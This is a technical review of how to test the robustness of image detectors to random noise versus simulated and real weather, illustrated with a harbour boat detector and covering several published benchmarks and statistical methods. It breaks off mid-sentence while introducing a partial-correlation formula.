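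The strength scale is uneven. In simulated snow, every detector's confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then gradually recovered as the snow got heavier. In rain, confidence fell suddenly at about 40% and 60%. Since all the detectors reacted at the same strengths, Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the simulation software. They add that the percentages can't serve as operating limits until someone calibrates them against visibility or rainfall.

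The same method was used to study how training affects a detector that finds cones around a racetrack, by comparing four versions of it. Training on simulated bad weather and light, along with more pictures of orange cones, raised the average point of first failure from 83.9% to 89.6%. Additional training brought no further gain. The improvement was largest for sun flare, from 65% to 92.5%, but in snow every retrained version did worse than the original.

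### Searching for the failure point

Trying every step is slow. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a faster search on image classifiers. It applied the standard haze equation with a single haze level, ε, for the whole picture, where ε is one minus the transmission. At ε = 0.7, 30% of the light gets through, the same as for an object 80 m away in haze with a visibility of 200 m (under the 5% definition).

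For each picture the classifier gets right in clear air, the search first tries ε = 0.5. If the classifier's answer is wrong, the search tries 0.25 next, and if it is right, the search tries 0.75. Each further try halves the interval between the highest ε known to give a right answer and the lowest known to give a wrong one. After nine tries the interval is narrower than 0.002. Raising ε in steps of 0.002 could take 500 tries.

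These failure points give an accuracy curve for the whole classifier, because its accuracy at ε = 0.3 is the share of pictures that fail only above 0.3. Paterson and colleagues drew such curves for six classifiers of German speed-limit signs, using 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Model 3A was the most accurate on clean pictures, at 98.8% compared with 98.4% for model 3B, but 3B was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. Among the four simpler models, 2A was the most accurate on clean pictures but lost its lead in even a little haze.

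The models' ranking also depended on the condition. 3B was better than 3A when contrast changed, and 2B performed fairly well in haze but badly when contrast changed. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle able to measure haze could switch between models as the haze thickens. The harbour could do the same with detectors A and B if it has a visibility sensor.

One of their curves shows why a tester should look at each class separately. Haze at any level hardly affected the score for one of the seven signs. At ε = 1 the picture is a plain rectangle of haze colour, and both 3A and 3B assigned such rectangles to that class, so they classified that sign correctly even when it wasn't visible.

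### When the search misses a failure

Halving the interval works only if a model that fails at one haze level also fails at every higher one. Paterson and colleagues found a picture that breaks this rule, a truck from CIFAR-10:

| Haze level | Answer of model 4A |
|---|---|
| 0.050 | truck |
| 0.072 | automobile |
| 0.150 | automobile |
| 0.180 | truck |
| 0.200 | truck |
| 0.365 | bird |

The search placed the first failure at 0.365. To end there, the detector must have been wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25, so the search never tried any level below 0.25. The detector actually first failed at 0.072, in haze about a fifth as strong.

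*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mAP of four detectors fell steadily as the severity of mixed corruptions rose, but individual objects could still have disappeared and come back, as long as more disappeared than returned at each step. Pettersen and Zhu tested the strengths one by one because, they say, it is unclear whether a detector that fails at one strength keeps failing at higher ones. Steps of 2.5% would probably have caught the truck's first failure, since the answer was wrong at both 0.072 and 0.1, but they could miss a failure that covers a narrower range of strengths.

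A reasonable compromise for the harbour is to test the detector on every boat at about 20 strengths, then search more finely between the last success and the first failure. The tester should also report how many boats reappeared after being missed, because a boat that comes and goes as the fog drifts may be harder for the harbour's staff to handle than one that stays hidden.

### Proof instead of testing

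Paterson and colleagues found the truck's early failure by formal verification, which uses mathematics to cover every haze level in a range instead of a sample. They used a program called Marabou to search for a haze level, between 0 and a chosen limit, at which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Marabou combines this condition, the haze formula and the network's calculations into a set of equations and inequalities. If it finds a haze level that satisfies them all, that level is a failure. If it proves that none exists, the classifier is right at every level up to the limit.

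The method suits simple networks because many of them use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Uniform haze changes each pixel's value along a straight line as ε rises, and ReLU only adds bends. Each class score plotted against ε is therefore a series of straight segments, so a program can calculate exactly where a wrong class overtakes the right one.

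Paterson and colleagues verified 30 pictures of one speed-limit sign on each of their two smallest sign models, 1A and 1B. For all of them, the failure point from the search was correct. They also used Marabou to find the smallest worst-case pixel change that causes an error. Here each brightness value may move up or down by at most a given amount, and the program looks for the most harmful combination. Three of the published results are:

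| Picture | 1A: pixel change | 1B: pixel change | 1A: haze | 1B: haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On picture 4, model 1A tolerates a smaller pixel change than 1B but more haze, so which model is more robust depends on the measure. On each of the other two pictures, both models tolerate the same pixel change, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze as 1B on one and 1B tolerates more on the other.

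The classifiers are small, with clean accuracies of 82% and 85%. The published pixel limits are all 0.002, 0.006 or 0.010, so the gap between the models on picture 4 may be a single step of the search. The main limitation is that the study tested worst-case pixel changes, which are attacks, and didn't test random noise. The result is evidence that resistance to attacks doesn't predict resistance to haze, but it isn't direct evidence about tests with random noise.

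The guarantee also covers only one picture, one model, one haze colour and one formula, so it doesn't extend to another picture of the same sign or to real haze. If haze thickened with distance, each pixel would fade along an exponential curve as the haze grew, and a program built for straight lines would have to approximate that curve.

Verification is also limited by the size of the network. Each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of combinations a verifier may have to consider doubles with each one added. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of a detector for sonar images, calls verification infeasible in most cases for detectors the size of YOLOX, and uses attacks instead. A detector's output is also more complicated than a single class. *VerifIoU* (2024) shows how to prove that a box around a runway keeps enough overlap with the true one under small pixel changes, but leaves YOLO models and the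 step that merges duplicate boxes to future work.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a YOLO task, but with a much smaller backbone than the original and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. A picture of 640 by 640 has about 150 times as many pixels. The task only requires a proof that at least one box still marks the same object with enough confidence. So testing many strengths on many pictures is the realistic choice for the harbour's detector.

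### Matching noise with haze

If the harbour's tester wants to know whether haze is harder for the detector than random noise, they have to match the strengths of the two on some common measure for the comparison to be fair.

The most obvious way to match haze with noise is by average pixel change. If a picture differs from the haze colour by 0.40 on average (root mean square, the same kind of average as σ), haze of 0.25 changes it by 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, which matches Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10. If 0.40 is instead the mean absolute difference, the matching noise is σ = 0.125, so a tester should state which average they used. The match also varies between pictures. In a pale scene that differs from the haze colour by only 0.20, the same haze matches noise with σ = 0.05.

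Pixel change is a poor measure of conditions at the harbour. A haze level of 0.25 on a boat 500 m away corresponds to a visibility of about 5 km, which is too clear to count as fog. When visibility falls to 500 m, the haze level for the same boat is 0.95, and the matching noise level is 0.38, the strongest setting in the standard noise test.

The tester could instead choose strengths of noise and haze that make the boat equally hard for people to find, using the kind of human limit described earlier. Or the tester could choose strengths that the camera's own noise and the fog each exceed for the same number of hours a year in use. Visibility at the harbour is below 1 km for 1.7% of the year, and during that time the haze level at 500 m is at least 0.78. In the table, the noise strengths in the last two rows and all the detector's results are invented.

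| Matched on | Noise (σ) | Boats found in noise | Haze level | Boats found in haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pixel change | 0.10 | 80% | 0.25 | 87% |
| Difficulty for people | 0.40 | 30% | 0.80 | 40% |
| Likelihood in use | 0.05 | 88% | 0.78 | 42% |

The detector is the same in every row, but noise is harder in the first two rows and haze is much harder in the last. Matching pixel change is useful for studying how a network reacts to different kinds of damage of equal size. Matching human difficulty makes sense when the detector will replace a watchman. Matching likelihood in use is the right basis for deciding whether to install the detector, because it leads to an estimate of how many boats the harbour will miss.

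Testers often only need to choose between detectors. They can rank the detectors by their noise curves, rank them again by their haze curves, and check whether the same one comes first. This doesn't require knowing which condition is harder or how much noise is equivalent to a given amount of haze. Both tests do need to cover realistic strengths, because the ranking can change with strength, as it did for models 3A and 3B. If the two rankings differ, only pictures taken in real fog can show which is the better guide.

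However the two tests are matched, the tester should set one confidence threshold beforehand and use it in both. Lowering it only for the hazy pictures would make haze look easier than it is.

### Using the same pictures in both tests

The tester should make a noisy copy and a hazy copy of every picture and compare the results boat by boat, so that differences between the boats can't cause a difference in score.

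Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the detector finds 150 of 200 boats in noise and 134 in haze, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the two tests use separate sets of pictures, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so haze might not be harder. If they use the same pictures, and the detector finds 24 boats only in noise and 8 only in haze, the interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. It is narrower because the other 168 boats, found in both or missed in both, no longer add uncertainty.

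No simple formula gives the uncertainty in mAP, because the score depends on how all the detections in the test set rank against each other. The usual solution is the bootstrap. The tester draws pictures at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and then computes the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used this method to put an interval around each detector's average precision.

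To compare the two tests, the tester keeps the noisy and hazy copies of each picture together, computes both scores from every sample, and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) recommends this paired bootstrap for language software because it works with any score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wide interval containing zero may only mean there was too little data to find a difference. At the harbour, successive video frames of one boat are nearly identical, so drawing single frames would make the interval far too narrow. The tester should draw whole boat passages instead.

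*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses image classifiers to examine what else can be learned from the pairs. A fall in accuracy equals the share of pictures that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A fall of 5 points could mean that 5% went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 20% went from right to wrong and 15% went the other way. A classifier in the second case is much less stable, even though its accuracy falls by the same amount.

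Totals also hide changes in confidence. In an example from the paper, a system acts only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. It classifies two clean pictures correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the perturbation, it classifies one correctly with a confidence of 0.6 and the other incorrectly with 0.8. If the picture that began at 0.9 is now misclassified, the system has gone from acting on a correct answer to acting on an error. If that picture is still classified correctly, the system has only stopped acting on it. Counts of how many pictures improved or got worse can't distinguish these cases either, so the harbour's tester should save the result and confidence for every boat under every condition, not only the totals.

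Testers can also use these records to choose which pictures to test physically. Wei and colleagues ran 44 classifiers on pictures with 18 synthetic corruptions, and ranked the pictures by the average probability each classifier gave to the right class. They then compared the ranking with results on photographs of the same pictures, displayed on a screen or printed. Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When the pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean picture instead, the riskiest 20% contained 58% and 36%.

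The ranking lost most of its value when the researchers swapped scores between pictures of the same class, so pairing each score with its own picture was essential. But under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was barely better than chance. Photographs of screens and prints also differ from images taken in fog, so a harbour that used this method to choose which boats to film again in bad weather should include some chosen at random, to check that the ranking works in those conditions.

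## What have such tests found on roads, at sea and from the air?

In 2018, *Putting image manipulations in context* tested person detectors with standard perturbations, which ignore the scene, and with stereo-based haze and defocus. Several of the best detectors of the time failed catastrophically under both kinds of perturbation, sometimes after a change that people could barely see.

The researchers picked out the images in which moderate blur or haze most changed the result of the detector MS-CNN. To keep detecting the person in these images, engineers would have to accept 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image.

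Suppose the farm vehicle's camera takes ten images a second, and its detector raises one false alarm in 100,000 images, or about one every three hours. With 1,000 times as many false alarms, the vehicle would stop every ten seconds, and with 100,000 times as many, every image would raise one. No farmer would accept either rate, so the threshold would stay where it was and the detector would miss the person.

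These are the worst images, so they show how badly a detector can fail in moderate haze but not how often. They also don't show that haze is worse than noise, since standard perturbations caused collapses too.

Simpler perturbations sometimes predicted the results of the stereo-based ones, so a tester with a single camera may manage with plain blur or uniform haze. Both still model a physical condition, so the result doesn't mean that random noise would work as well. Six of the eight researchers returned to the choice between general and specific tests in a longer paper, *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021).

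The best-known early results for detectors come from the generic benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues, which applied the 15 common corruptions to everyday photographs and street scenes. Standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance. Training on stylized images, which keep a picture's content but change its look, made them substantially more robust. These results are averages over noise, blur, weather and digital damage, so they can't show whether a test built for one place of use would find anything more.

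### Ships in noise and rain

A benchmark for self-steering boats allows a direct comparison. *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 15 common corruptions and adds ten for work on water. Four are single conditions: rain, droplets on the lens, sun glare and occlusion, which hides part of the scene behind a square. Five are pairs that often occur together, such as rain with fog, and the last is a random pair.

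Wang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families of fast detectors. Three families, YOLOv8, SSD and NanoDet-Plus, are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of a picture. RT-DETR also uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. The largest test set comes from SeaShips, a collection of 7,000 pictures of six kinds of ship, taken from the shore. They trained every model five times on clean pictures and averaged the results.

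The table shows what percentage of its clean score (mAP at 50% IoU) each model family kept. Each figure averages the published results over all five severities and all models in the family.

| Perturbations | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR | SSD | NanoDet-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 80 | 79 | 57 | 55 |
| All 15 common corruptions | 86 | 86 | 79 | 78 |
| Rain, droplets, glare and occlusion | 92 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
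| The five chosen pairs | 67 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

Random noise lowered detection scores more than any of the four single conditions chosen for water. YOLOv8, for example, kept 81% of its score in Gaussian noise, 85% in rain, 87% with occlusion, 96% in glare and 99% with droplets on the lens. From these figures, a tester could conclude that the conditions chosen for water were hardly worth adding.

However, nobody matched the strength of the noise to that of the new items. The noise levels come from ImageNet-C, whose strongest setting is very harsh. Wang and colleagues set the levels of the new items through calibration, visual judgement and relevance to work at sea. Some of these levels are mild. The weakest occlusion covers only background near the ship, and the glow of the strongest glare has a radius of 90 pixels in a picture 1,080 pixels high.

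### The best detector in noise was the worst in rain

Comparing the order of the detectors avoids the problem of unmatched strengths. Of the 13 models, the largest RT-DETR kept the biggest share of its score in Gaussian noise and the smallest in rain. Multiplying the shares by the clean scores gives the mAP for this model and the largest SSD:

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
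| RT-DETR-R50 | 100 | 87 | 75 |
| SSD-ResNet-50 | 96 | 56 | 87 |

A harbour that used a noise test to choose between RT-DETR and SSD would choose RT-DETR, which is the worse detector in simulated rain. This is the clearest case in the benchmark of a condition-based item revealing something the noise items missed. RT-DETR does have an advantage that this score doesn't show, because it leads SSD by 85 to 71 on clean pictures when the boxes must also fit more closely.

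It isn't clear why RT-DETR does badly in rain. The simulated rain consists of 2,000 to 4,500 thin streaks, and averaging over neighbouring pixels removes a connected streak less easily than independent noise. But that should hurt every detector family, and SSD and NanoDet-Plus both kept about 90% of their scores.

Other conditions agreed with noise much better. A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The published scores of the 13 models give these values:

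| Condition compared with Gaussian noise | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Droplets on the lens | 0.9 |
| Sun glare | 0.8 |
| Fog | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.4 |
| Rain | −0.4 |

The noise test alone would therefore have ranked the detectors almost correctly for droplets, glare and fog, but misleadingly for rain. The 13 models come from only four families, and models in a family tend to behave alike, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they would be with 13 unrelated models. The fog was also the generic fog from ImageNet-C.

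### When a good fog score is misleading

YOLOv8 kept 97% of its score in that fog but only 63% when the pictures simply lost contrast. Uniform haze also mainly reduces contrast, and the contrast test evidently fades the ships much more than the fog test does. The detector's performance in thick haze at the harbour could therefore be closer to the contrast result than to the fog result.

With reduced contrast, RT-DETR kept 92% of its score, while YOLOv8 kept less than two-thirds. In Gaussian noise, RT-DETR kept 80% and YOLOv8 81%, so a noise test alone would have shown no reason to prefer either.

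The training pictures may matter as much as the detector. Wang and colleagues also trained YOLOv8 on videos from Singapore, some filmed in real fog, and on pictures of Belgian waterways taken from a barge or a drone. The smallest YOLOv8 scored higher in fog on the Singapore pictures than on the Belgian ones (90% against 78%), but much lower in noise (57% against 77%). The researchers suggest that the real fog in the training pictures helped. This is plausible but unproven, because the two sets also show different objects and the Belgian test has only 83 pictures for each perturbation.

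### Is a larger model worth the money?

Larger models were more robust on average in all four families. They are also slower. On the graphics card Wang and colleagues used, the smallest YOLOv8 processed 153 pictures a second and the largest 56. A boat with a small computer can afford the larger model only if the gain is worth it, and the answer depends on the test:

| Models and pictures | Share kept in Gaussian noise | Share kept in rain |
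|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 on the Singapore pictures, smallest to largest | 57% to 61% | 63% to 92% |
| RT-DETR on SeaShips, smallest to largest | 73% to 87% | 76% to 76% |

In tests with noise alone, the larger YOLOv8 doesn't seem worth using over the smaller one, while the larger RT-DETR does. Rain reverses both results. Each comparison uses the same rain and the same noise for the small model and the large one, so unmatched strengths can't explain the reversal.

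### Two mild problems can make a serious one

The pairs of conditions produced the worst failures in the benchmark. The largest RT-DETR lost less than 1% of its score with droplets alone, 6% with reduced contrast alone, and 32% with both. The smallest YOLOv8 lost 43% with reduced contrast alone and almost 60% with both. In one example, a YOLOv8 model detected a cargo ship in a picture with droplets and in another with low contrast, but missed it when the picture had both.

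The way the software draws drops may explain part of this. It makes pixels black where light can't pass through the edge of a drop. If it lowers the contrast before adding the drops, the rims stay black while the ships fade. Real drops can have dark edges too, but these should be fainter under a dull sky. It would be worth repeating the test with fainter rims.

Combining noise with low contrast did less extra harm. The largest RT-DETR kept 87% of its score in noise and 83% in noise with low contrast. A tester who tried only this combination would have missed the trouble with droplets. Frost with fog was also much worse than either alone, while glare with motion blur lowered YOLOv8's score by only 6%. It therefore seems necessary to test the specific pairs that occur at the harbour.

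The detector most often missed small objects such as fishing boats. Perturbations also caused false alarms, wrong classes and poorly placed boxes. In one crowded picture, the detector counted a single container ship as two. Such errors can make a boat that steers itself turn unnecessarily to avoid a ship that isn't there, or collide with a fishing boat it didn't detect.

### Driving instead of labelling pictures

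In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco also tested a network that drives, because a lower score on still pictures doesn't show what a vehicle would do. They collected 38 types of perturbation from earlier research and kept 32 that left the pictures valid as road scenes.

The two systems tested were SegFormer, a segmentation model, and DAVE-2, which takes a picture of the road and directly outputs steering and throttle commands. Neither is a detector. SegFormer was tested on computer-generated street scenes, and DAVE-2 in two driving simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with a separately trained network for each simulator.

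The researchers set the strength of each perturbation by eye. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This roughly matches noise and fog by how hard they make the scene for people to understand, but one team's judgement is much less reliable than a study with many viewers.

In each simulator, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five strengths of each perturbation, or 50 drives per perturbation. It completed every road when there were no perturbations. The segmentation score is the mean IoU over all classes, which was 0.66 on clean pictures.

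| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Drives completed in Udacity | Drives completed in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Noise harmed the segmentation model much more than snow did, but the reverse was true for the driving network in Udacity. In Donkey Car, neither had much effect, and contrast was the most harmful of the five. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the differences between simulators to how the cars move. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car moves the car directly according to the commands.

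The study can't show that noise harms the parts of a vehicle and weather harms the whole, because SegFormer isn't a part of DAVE-2. The two networks have different tasks and training pictures, and any of these differences could have changed the order.

The kinds of failure also differed. In Udacity, snow caused 35 failures, and in every one the car left the road. Gaussian noise caused seven, five of them because the car hadn't finished within 200 seconds. Even on the roads it completed in noise, the car was much less steady. A measure of how quickly it drifted sideways, relative to the width of the lane, rose from about 3% to 45% in noise, compared with 14% in snow, so noise revealed this problem more clearly. An engineer who tested only with noise would have fixed the unsteadiness, perhaps without learning that snow sends the car off the road.

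### Weather inside the simulated scene

The fog and snow in that comparison are generic effects added to finished pictures. Lambertenghi and colleagues also used scenes in which a computer generated both the street and the weather. These scenes are closer to a context-specific test, though still artificial.

Generated fog cut SegFormer's score from 0.66 to 0.37. The fog overlay cut it to 0.56 on average and to 0.29 at its strongest level, so the overlay's average was a poor guide to the score in this generated fog. The figures don't show that generated fog is inherently harder, because nobody matched the strengths of the generated weather to those of the overlays. Generated rain cut the score to 0.39, and none of the 32 perturbations was rain.

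The driving network also did badly in the weather built into Udacity's simulator. On a new set of roads, it completed 64% in clear conditions, 42% in rain, 35% in snow, 14% in fog and 21% under a starry night sky. With the earlier brightness overlay on daylight pictures, 92% of drives had succeeded, so that test did not predict the low completion rate at night.

The paper reports a 5% success rate for the darkest scene and calls it the most challenging condition. But it lists only seven failures there, which would mean a success rate of 50% if failures correspond to success rates as they do in the other rows. The 5% figure looks like a misprint, and fog was probably the hardest condition.

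Generic perturbations were more useful for training. After SegFormer trained on another scene with the perturbations applied, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in generated fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in generated rain. After similar training, DAVE-2 completed 57% of roads in fog, up from 14%, and 78% at night, up from 21%.

Earlier experiments found that training with noise alone made classifiers worse in fog, but this training combined noise with many other perturbations. Some of the gain may also come from training on more scenes and roads. In clear conditions, SegFormer improved from 0.66 to 0.72, and DAVE-2 completed 78% of the roads instead of 64%. Training the same networks on the extra scenes and roads without perturbations would separate the two effects.

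### Small objects seen from above

People and cars seen from the air are usually small, and one picture often contains many of them. Pathak and colleagues studied detectors that look for objects described in words, and found that small objects and crowded pictures both make a detector more sensitive to image damage.

One of their perturbations, pixelation, imitates a loss of detail by shrinking the picture and enlarging it again. Each level of severity halves the width and height of the shrunken picture. At level 3, a car 32 pixels long shrinks to four pixels before it is enlarged, which leaves about as much detail as a photograph taken from eight times as far away.

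Scores on pixelated everyday photographs varied enormously:

| Model | mAP on clean pictures | mAP on pixelated pictures | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| YOLO-World-XL | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |

Pixelation did no measurable harm to any detector family on the ship pictures. Differences in pixelation strength and object size could both explain the contrast with the drone results. A developer who saw only the ship results might have stopped testing for pixelation, which would be a serious mistake for a drone.

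Pathak and colleagues found that detectors kept more of their score for objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than for those of at most 32 by 32. Robustness began to fall once a picture contained more than three objects, and levelled off at around ten objects. Overlap between objects had little effect.

These effects can make a whole test set too easy. At the fourth level of pixelation, detectors kept about 60% of their score on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller collections, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO's everyday photographs. About half the ODinW-13 pictures show a single object, compared with 12% in COCO, and only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with 42% in COCO. A drone operator who relied on the ODinW-13 result would expect far too much of a detector.

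The researchers chose their perturbations in an unusual way, by examining features (the numbers a network calculates from a picture) rather than judging whether a picture looked like bad weather. On real road pictures, cloudy and overcast scenes formed clusters separate from the clear ones, while snow and rain changed the features little. They chose simulated air turbulence to represent the first pattern and motion blur for the second.

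This lets testers choose a test by its effect on the network, but two conditions that shift the features similarly can still cause different mistakes. The road pictures also have no matching pictures of the same scenes in clear weather. An overcast street may differ from a sunny one in traffic as well as light, and the method can't fully separate the two.

The study found that damage affects the early layers of a network most, so Pathak and colleagues built a small add-on to protect them. They trained GLIP-T, with and without the add-on, on one set of drone pictures and tested it on another, VisDrone. When boxes needed an IoU of at least 50% to count, the original model scored 27.1, the fully retrained model 30.6 and the model with the add-on 31.0. When the boxes had to fit more closely, both trained versions scored lower than the original. The add-on helped the model find more objects with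 only about 1% as many trainable parameters as the full model, but it didn't make the boxes more accurate.

None of these overhead results compares random noise with a condition such as haze on the same detector. They give good reason to test small objects separately, whichever perturbation the tester uses.

### What noise tests are good for

A noise test is fast and needs no knowledge of the site. When Lambertenghi and colleagues timed the perturbations on small pictures with an ordinary laptop chip, most took less than 10 milliseconds. A developer can run such a test every time the detector changes, long before knowing which harbour will buy it.

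A noise test can also reveal general fragility. SSD and NanoDet-Plus lost over 40% of their scores in noise, and both also did worse than the other two families in fog and with droplets. A buyer who rejected them after the noise test would have been right about fog and droplets but wrong about rain. In the surveillance benchmark OD-VIRAT (2025), severe Gaussian noise cut the mAP of the detector RetinaNet to about a third. A loss that large is worth investigating even if the camera will never produce so much noise.

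Some cameras produce a lot of noise in the dark. On the Singapore pictures, shot noise reduced YOLOv8's score to 51% of its value without added noise. If a harbour's detector must work at night, noise is one of its conditions of use, and the tester should choose the noise strength based on the camera's exposure and the light on the quay.

A poor noise score is therefore more informative than a good one, because it gives the developer a reason to look for the cause at once. A good score doesn't show how the detector will perform in rain, in low contrast or with a wet lens, and the detector may have achieved it only because its developers trained it on noise.

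The table shows which failures appeared under each kind of test, and whether the strengths were matched.

| Study | Failures with noise or other generic changes | Failures with modelled conditions | Were the strengths matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Putting image manipulations in context*, person detectors | Collapse after barely visible changes | People almost lost in moderate haze | No direct comparison with noise |
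| Michaelis and colleagues, detectors | Loss of 40% to 70% of the score over 15 corruptions | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Wang and colleagues, ship detectors | Large losses in noise, especially for SSD and NanoDet-Plus | RT-DETR weak in rain; large losses with droplets and low contrast together | No, but the change in ranking doesn't depend on it |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, segmentation | Large loss in noise, little in overlaid snow | Large losses in generated fog and rain | Overlays roughly, by eye; generated weather not matched |
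| Lambertenghi and colleagues, driving in Udacity | Wobbling and timeouts in noise; leaving the road in overlaid snow | Many failures in generated fog and at night | Overlays roughly, by eye; generated weather not matched |
| Pathak and colleagues, detectors guided by words | Small and crowded objects lost in pixelated pictures | Losses with turbulence and motion blur | No |

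## Do failures in simulated weather match failures in real weather?

Most of the failures described so far happened on computer-altered images. They matter to the harbour only if its detector also fails in real fog. Proxy validity is how well results under a simulated condition predict results under the real one.

A simulation may correctly predict which detector is best without predicting how much each one's score will drop. Suppose the harbour tests three detectors in simulated fog and later films real fog of the same visibility. The scores below are invented.

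| Detector | Clear air | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| D | 75 | 50 | 35 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 25 |

The simulation ranks the three detectors correctly, whereas the clear-air scores would have reversed the order. The simulation also understates every loss by 15 points, so a harbour can rely on it to choose between the detectors but not to judge whether C is good enough.

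Even if a simulation correctly predicts how many boats a detector will miss, it may not predict which ones. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 100 boats in simulated fog and 40 of the same 100 in real fog. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 16 boats would be in both, so an overlap of 16 would mean that the simulation predicted which boats were missed no better than chance. An engineer who studied the simulated misses to decide which hulls need more training pictures would then mostly be studying the wrong ones.

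Evidence for one of these predictions doesn't support the others, and each needs different data. Checking the order requires scores for many models in both conditions. Checking the size of the loss requires clear and foggy pictures that differ in little except the fog. Checking individual boats requires pictures of the same boats in both conditions, which are easiest to get with a fixed camera and moored boats. Most published comparisons concern the order or the average loss. Wei and colleagues came closest to checking individual pictures, using photographs of screens and prints, but they tested classifiers and their photographs contained no weather.

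### A good average and a poor result for fog

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked the order on a large scale, using segmentation models that covered 26 combinations of architecture and backbone. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany.

The researchers applied the 15 common corruptions to the Cityscapes validation pictures. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They then ran the same models on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog, and compared the two sets of scores.

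They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation *r*, which is 1 if the points for all the models lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The last column of the table converts *r* into the probability that the simulated and real tests agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, compared with 50% for random guessing.

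| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation | Agreement on the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The correlation with ACDC was slightly higher when the researchers scored each model by its worst corruption result instead of its average. Other ways of scoring the models gave similar results.

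Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers therefore don't need to collect pictures of real bad weather. They warn that the proxy is more reliable for some conditions than others. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from the same group, counts even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as further support for synthetic tests, because they are positive.

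The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which of two segmentation models is generally more robust. It is much less useful to the harbour, whose main problem is fog. Choosing between two models by testing them on synthetic fog would give the right answer about 61% of the time, which is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to justify the effort.

Synthetic frost predicted the results in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The frost corruption overlays a semi-transparent photograph of frost on the picture, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may affect a model similarly to fog. The difference may also be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap. With 26 independent models, they would be −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.40 to 0.84 for frost. The real uncertainty is larger because the models share architectures and backbones.

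The snow results show that visual similarity is a poor guide to whether failures in simulated weather match those in real weather. Synthetic and real snow had the strongest correlation of all, although the researchers point out that they look different to people.

### Two poor stand-ins

The correlation for brightness is low because this corruption makes pictures lighter, while night makes them darker and adds noise, lamps and headlights. The standard code for the common corruptions adds a fixed amount to the brightness of every pixel (0.3 at severity 3, on a scale from 0 to 1). The low correlation shows that overexposure is a bad substitute for night, but it doesn't show how well simulated darkness would do.

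Generic synthetic fog has a similar problem because it ignores distance. Agnihotri and colleagues leave corruptions that account for distance to future work and didn't try other severities. Their result is therefore a good reason to distrust generic fog, but it doesn't show whether fog built from a distance map and a measured visibility would rank the models correctly, which is what the harbour needs to know.

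### Does the simulation add anything to the clean score?

A model that beats another in clear weather will probably also beat it on corrupted pictures and in real rain. This alone produces a correlation between scores on corrupted pictures and scores in real rain. The harbour already has the clear-weather scores, so it should check how much adding the simulated test improves predictions of performance in real rain.

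A partial correlation answers this by removing the part that the clean score explains. Let *s* be the score on synthetic corruptions, *r* the score on real ones and *c* the clean score. The formula is

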